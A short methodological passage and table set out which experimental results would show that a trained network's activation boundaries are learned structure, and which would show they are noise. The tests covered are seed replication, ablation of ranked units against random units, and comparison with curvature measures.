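No single test can decide whether the boundaries are learned structure or noise. The evidence for learned structure would be strongest if the same large jumps reappeared under new seeds and new data, the network relied on them more than on random units, and they improved predictions beyond what curvature provides. Noise would be best supported if boundary positions agreed no better than chance, ranked units mattered no more than random ones, and the jumps did not improve predictions.

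| Result | Conclusion it permits | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| The count changes with grid spacing, radius or tolerance | None until the measurement is stable | Neither |
| Counts and jumps on real segments match those of the untrained network | No sign that training rearranged these boundaries | Noise |
| Counts differ from the untrained network's, but shuffled labels produce the same difference | Training moved boundaries to fit the examples, not the categories | Neither |
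| Correct labels change the density, but large jumps agree between seeds no better than their density predicts | The average is learned and the individual positions are largely accidental | Noise for single boundaries, structure for density |
| Large jumps return in the same places under new seeds and separate halves of the data | The task largely fixes these boundaries | Structure |
| Ranked units do no more damage than random sets | The network does not rely specially on these units, though it may still rely on the whole pattern | Noise for single boundaries |
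| Ranked units do much more damage than random sets, and the gap is larger than in the baseline networks | The network relies on particular nonlinearities that training produced | Structure |
| Boundary measurements add nothing to gradient and curvature | For this behaviour, the boundaries are a stand-in for curvature | Noise |
| Boundary measurements improve predictions for new inputs and new networks | The boundaries carry information that the curvature measurements miss | Structure |
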